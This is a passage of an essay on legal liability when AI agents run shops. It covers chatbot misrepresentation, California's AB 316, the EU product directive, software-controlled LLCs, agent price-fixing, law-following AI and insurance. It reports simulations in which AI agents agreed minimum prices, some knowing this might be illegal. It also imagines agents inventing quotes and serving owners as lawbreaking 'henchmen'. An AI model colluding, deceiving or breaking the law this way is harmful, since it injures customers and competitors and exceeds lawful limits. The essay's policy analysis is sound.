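After this decision, a business can't rely on blaming its chatbot, but the decision is narrow. Business Law Today points out that it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. The claim, for negligent misrepresentation, succeeded partly because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a business that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defence. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case gives little guidance on agents that negotiate or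 spend money.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which Assembly Bill 316 added, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow, which seems right, because it removes one defence but doesn't give victims a new ground for suing. If the lamp shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a lamp is safe in a bathroom, the customer still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The owner can't argue in her defence that the agent acted on its own, but she can try to put part of the blame on the model's developer.

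The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) goes further for some harms. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against an importer or certain other companies in the supply chain. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

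But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It could help a customer whose lamp caught fire, but not one who never received a lamp or a promised refund. The hotel couldn't use it to recover the cost of late lamps. Most of the harms in the shop trials and simulations were also financial.

At FIDO's 2026 conference, specialists were still discussing how to apply delegation laws developed for human representatives to AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules.

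### A company with no human in control

All these rules assume there is a person or company to sue. At Andon Market, that is fairly clearly Andon Labs, because it signed the lease and formally employs the staff. But the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law already allows a company that no person owns or controls.

Bayern's method, set out in articles from 2014 and 2015, uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. A person forms an LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, so the program can do these things through it without being a legal person. Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argues that under some of them the operating agreement can override this rule.

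Lynn LoPucki accepts much of this legal argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but thinks the consequences would be dangerous. He expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. A program can't go to prison, so the threat of prison won't deter it. LoPucki adds that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company facing stricter rules in one place can move its registration to another.

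Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that legislators never meant to create companies without members. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that critics relied on a general feeling that courts would stop such companies rather than on the text of the laws. Even if Scherer is right, an owner could get much the same result by remaining a member and never checking what the company does.

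Such a company would also be hard to profit from. If it has no members, nobody has a right to its earnings, so a swindler would need some hidden way to take the money out, which would give investigators a trail to follow. This offers less protection against someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't care about money.

An ordinary company with one owner and almost no assets seems a more immediate danger. Suppose the fake lamp shop is an LLC that takes $500,000 from customers and keeps $5,000 in its account. Limited liability normally protects the owner's personal savings, but a court can set it aside if she used the company to commit fraud. Customers would have to identify her first, so bank checks on who controls a company can be more useful here than a rule about whether software may run one.

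### Price-fixing that no person knew about

In a cartel case, a victim may know which companies to sue but be unable to prove that they had an agreement. Two shops that watch each other's prices and separately decide to keep their own high generally do not violate the Sherman Act. Courts look for evidence of a shared commitment, such as an email proposing a minimum price.

In the vending simulations, agents agreed on minimum prices for drinks. Suppose the agents of two lamp shops agree by email never to charge less than $48 for a lamp, and neither owner reads the messages. The emails are good evidence that the agents coordinated, so the dispute would be over whether their agreement counts as the owners' agreement.

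A US company is generally responsible for what its employees do as part of their work, even if its managers didn't know. An agent isn't an employee, but contract law is a useful comparison. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which South and colleagues note that 49 states have adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person knew about it. It would be odd if an owner could enforce her agent's order for lamps but disown its agreement with competitors on prices. But the act concerns contracts, so it doesn't settle whether she is liable for a cartel her agent joins. A criminal case would be even harder, because prosecutors have to prove intent.

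In *VM Remonts* (2016), the European Court of Justice held that a company could be liable for collusion by an outside contractor if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. If courts treated agents like contractors, an owner who told her agent to maximise profit and let it email competitors might be liable on the third ground. The published simulations make it harder for her to claim that nobody could have foreseen a cartel.

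In *Eturas* (2016), the same court considered travel agencies whose shared booking system had sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that the agencies knew about it, but that any agency that knew and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part. Neither case decides whether a company counts as knowing something that only its AI agent has read.

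A law against harmful results, such as unexplained high prices, could also cover agents that match each other's prices without exchanging messages, but it might punish a shop that raised its prices because its costs went up.

### Agents that obey the law

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their owners order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to an owner and willing to break the law for her. They also argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person.

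A human bookkeeper might refuse to help a dishonest owner, and that check disappears when the owner replaces the bookkeeper with an agent. The proposal would restore it, and might also prevent agents from forming cartels that their owners never asked for.

Some vending agents recognised that price-fixing might be illegal and did it anyway, so knowing the law isn't enough to make an agent follow it. An agent would also have to deal with laws that are vague or differ between countries. If it refused to do anything a lawyer might object to, it would be of little use to the lamp shop. A developer could start by having the agent follow clear prohibitions, such as the ban on fixing prices with a competitor, and refer uncertain cases to a person.

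A swindler could also hide the facts from a law-following agent, or retrain an open model to stop obeying the law.

### Insurance

Insurance can pay a victim when the business can't. It can also give the owner a reason to be careful if the insurer charges less for an agent with a spending cap and independent records. But to set a fair price, the insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, and a handful of publicised shops is too few to estimate that.

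Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lamp shops, each with a 2 percent chance per year of causing a $50,000 loss. It should expect 20 claims a year, totaling $1 million, and could cover them by charging each shop $1,400. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will usually be fairly close to 20. But if 300 of the shops use the same agent and one attack works on all of them, the claims would come to $15 million, more than ten times the year's premiums. An insurer would therefore want to limit how many of its customers depended on one model.

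Coverage also depends on the policy's wording, because liability policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing. If an agent invents a quote to get a lower price, an insurer might call that deliberate, while the owner would say she did not intend it.

Some payment companies already offer narrower protection. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that American Express has committed to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. Ant International offers merchants a money-back guarantee against some risks specific to agents, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. Neither protection would clearly help the lamp customer, who bought exactly what he intended to buy.

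### When the operator is insolvent, abroad or unknown

| Measure | Insolvent | Abroad | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Adds no money | Shows where to sue | Gives a name, if the owner registered honestly |
| Signed payment records | Support a claim on a bank or guarantee | Same | Help trace the account that received the money |
| AB 316 | May help against a solvent developer | A judgment may be hard to enforce | Little help without a defendant |
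| EU directive | Other liable companies may pay, and states may set up compensation funds | Importer or EU representative may pay | A distributor that can't name its supplier may have to pay |
| Law-following agent | Can prevent the loss | Same | Same, unless the owner has altered the model |
| Insurance | Insurer pays, up to the policy limit | Works if the victim can reach the insurer | Needs a common fund |

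A common fund could work like Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers jointly pay for and which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for harms caused by agents would need a compulsory levy, perhaps on the companies that supply the models or process the payments. Honest businesses would end up paying some of the compensation for victims of fraudulent ones, as careful drivers now do for victims of uninsured drivers.

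Suing over a missing $50 lamp would cost the customer more than he could recover. If he paid by credit card, he can ask his bank to reverse the charge without finding out who Anna is. The bank will try to recover the money from the shop's payment company, which accepted the shop as a client and may have to bear the loss if the swindler has disappeared. That gives the payment company a good reason to check who is opening an account.
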